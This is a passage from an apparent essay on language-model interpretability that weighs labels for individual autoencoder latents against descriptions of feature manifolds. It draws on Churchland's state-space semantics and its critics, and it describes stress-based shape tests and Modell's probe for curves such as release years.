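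The atomist can also argue that many features may not lie on manifolds. *SAEExplainer* describes a latent that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which doesn't belong to any obvious range. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) says that its main examples of manifolds came from about an hour of filtering. It also shows four unfiltered examples, one of which combines words such as "global" and "international" with words such as "believe" and "feel". These look like two separate concepts.

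Four examples from an unusual kind of autoencoder are weak evidence of how common manifolds are, but they are a reason to limit the argument to latents that researchers have shown to share a range.

A more modest defence of labels is that they help readers follow the results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats them this way, as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. The argument against label-per-unit attribution does not affect this use. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million latents would cost $200, so researchers can also afford to use labels to find ranges worth studying.

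### Content from position

The first premise of the argument resembles state-space semantics, a theory that the philosopher Paul Churchland developed in the 1980s. Churchland proposed that a brain state gets its content from its position in a space of possible states. For taste, the axes might be the activity levels of a few kinds of receptor, with similar tastes at nearby points. On this theory, a language model's activation would represent Tuesday partly because of its distances from the activations for other days.

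Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticised the theory in *Holism* (1992), arguing that a position has no content until we know what the axes represent. If the theory assumes the contents of the axes, it doesn't explain where content comes from. If content instead depends on relations to all the other points, two people with slightly different spaces might not share any contents.

Churchland replied in 1998 that we can compare the distances between points in one network with those in another without matching the networks' axes. He drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks to classify colours from differently coded inputs and found similar patterns of distances among the networks' internal states. Comparing distances answers the demand for shared axes well, and it allows contents to be similar without being identical.

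But distances alone cannot determine which value each point represents, just as the spacing of positions on a clock dial cannot determine which one is zero. That must depend on something else, such as the words that cause each activation or the answers it leads to. So the atomist is right that a point's own connections matter, even if its position in the range matters too.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should not look for a single kind of representational vehicle in these models. On Mallory's account, directions in activation space have content, and so do the distances that attention heads compute between activations. But a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation exploits it, and we can add dimensions to a medium without adding any operations that use them.

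On Mallory's account, labeling directions makes sense, but the labels leave out any content in the relations between activations. The boundary heads in Haiku, which compare positions on two curves, fit this account well. The account does not guarantee that every direction in an autoencoder's dictionary has content for the model, since the dictionary may include a direction that the model never uses separately.

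### Describing and testing the whole range

When several latents cover a range of values, we can replace their separate labels with one description that gives the dimension, its shape in activation space, and the rule that links positions on that shape to values. In Haiku, the dimension is the number of characters since the last line break, the shape is a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, and the average activation for each count gives that count's position on the curve. The latents can still keep their labels as names for parts of the curve. Any part of the description could be wrong, so each needs its own test.

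Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a test for shapes. The researcher first chooses a hypothesis about the distances between values. Suppose that $y_i$ and $y_j$ are dates, written as fractions of a year. A straight line predicts the distance $|y_i-y_j|$, while a circle predicts

$$d_{ij} = 2\sin(\pi\delta), \qquad \delta = \min\big(|y_i-y_j|,\ 1-|y_i-y_j|\big).$$

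The method then looks for a linear projection $W$ of the activations that reproduces the predicted distances as closely as possible. The researcher applies it to activations $x_i$ that played no part in the fitting and calculates the *stress*, which is lower for a better fit:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues compared lines, circles, semicircles and clusters, among other shapes, on questions about time. In a typical prompt, three people do something on different dates or at different times, and the model has to name who did it first or last. Different quantities had different shapes, but each quantity's shape was largely the same across several model families.

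The shapes also changed with the question. The same dates could be arranged differently when the model had to name the person born in spring instead of the person who acted first. Neither a fixed label for a latent nor a single rule for the whole range would record this change, so the description may have to include the task.

A good fit does not show that the model uses the shape. Millière and Buckner (2026) stress this general limit of decoding in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Tiblias and colleagues therefore added noise to the activations. Noise in the subspace they had found made the models' answers worse, while equivalent noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use the subspace, but weaker evidence that they use the shape, because noise would also disrupt a set of unrelated codes stored there.

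The method also depends on the shapes that researchers think to propose, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that the stress scores for different shapes are often close. For example, if values are evenly spaced along a straight line, the stress is 0 for a line and only about 0.01 for a semicircle, a difference that a little noise could easily obscure. Tiblias and colleagues use repeated cross-validation and significance tests to choose between shapes, but a statistically reliable difference can still be small.

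Modell's probe does not require a hypothesis about the shape. It works on manifolds in superposition, where an activation $x$ also contains information unrelated to the value $z$ that interests the researcher. For release dates, the probe first looks for a function $f$ of the year that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict well. Leaving aside terms that penalise complexity, it minimises

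$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w^\top x_i-b\big)^2,$$

where $w$ and $b$ define the prediction. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a constant would be a perfect but useless solution. The probe then finds further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In a second stage, it uses linear regression to find the direction $u_k$ that goes with each function $f_k$. The resulting curve is

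$$\hat{\phi}(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\cdots+u_df_d(z).$$

This formula gives a position for every year in the range, including years with few examples. In Llama 2-7b, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, and the others describe how the curve bends.

Modell also rotated the first five functions so that each would be close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A similar rotation of 32 functions for places in the United States separated many of the states. Rotation changes the functions but not the manifold, so the same curve can be described in terms of either decades or smooth bends.

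The decades may also partly reflect the number of functions, because five functions that divide 70 years evenly would each cover 14 years, whatever the model's own categories were. State borders are irregular, so a match with them is less likely to come from the rotation alone.

Steering along the time curve worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's release decade, and had no effect from about layer 20. Success also varied considerably with the target year. To use the probe, a researcher must name the dimension and supply values for it, and the largest models may require tens of thousands of examples. The probe also assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the activation. That is doubtful for release dates, because musical genres come and go, so the fitted curve for time may include some information about genre.

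A stricter test of the rule would leave out some years. One could fit the curve without titles from 1974 to 1976, then steer the model towards 1975. If the model output "1975" for many different works, the rule would have predicted a position that the researcher never measured. An atomist might get the same result by combining the latents for neighbouring years, but would have to use the order of the years to choose which latents to combine.
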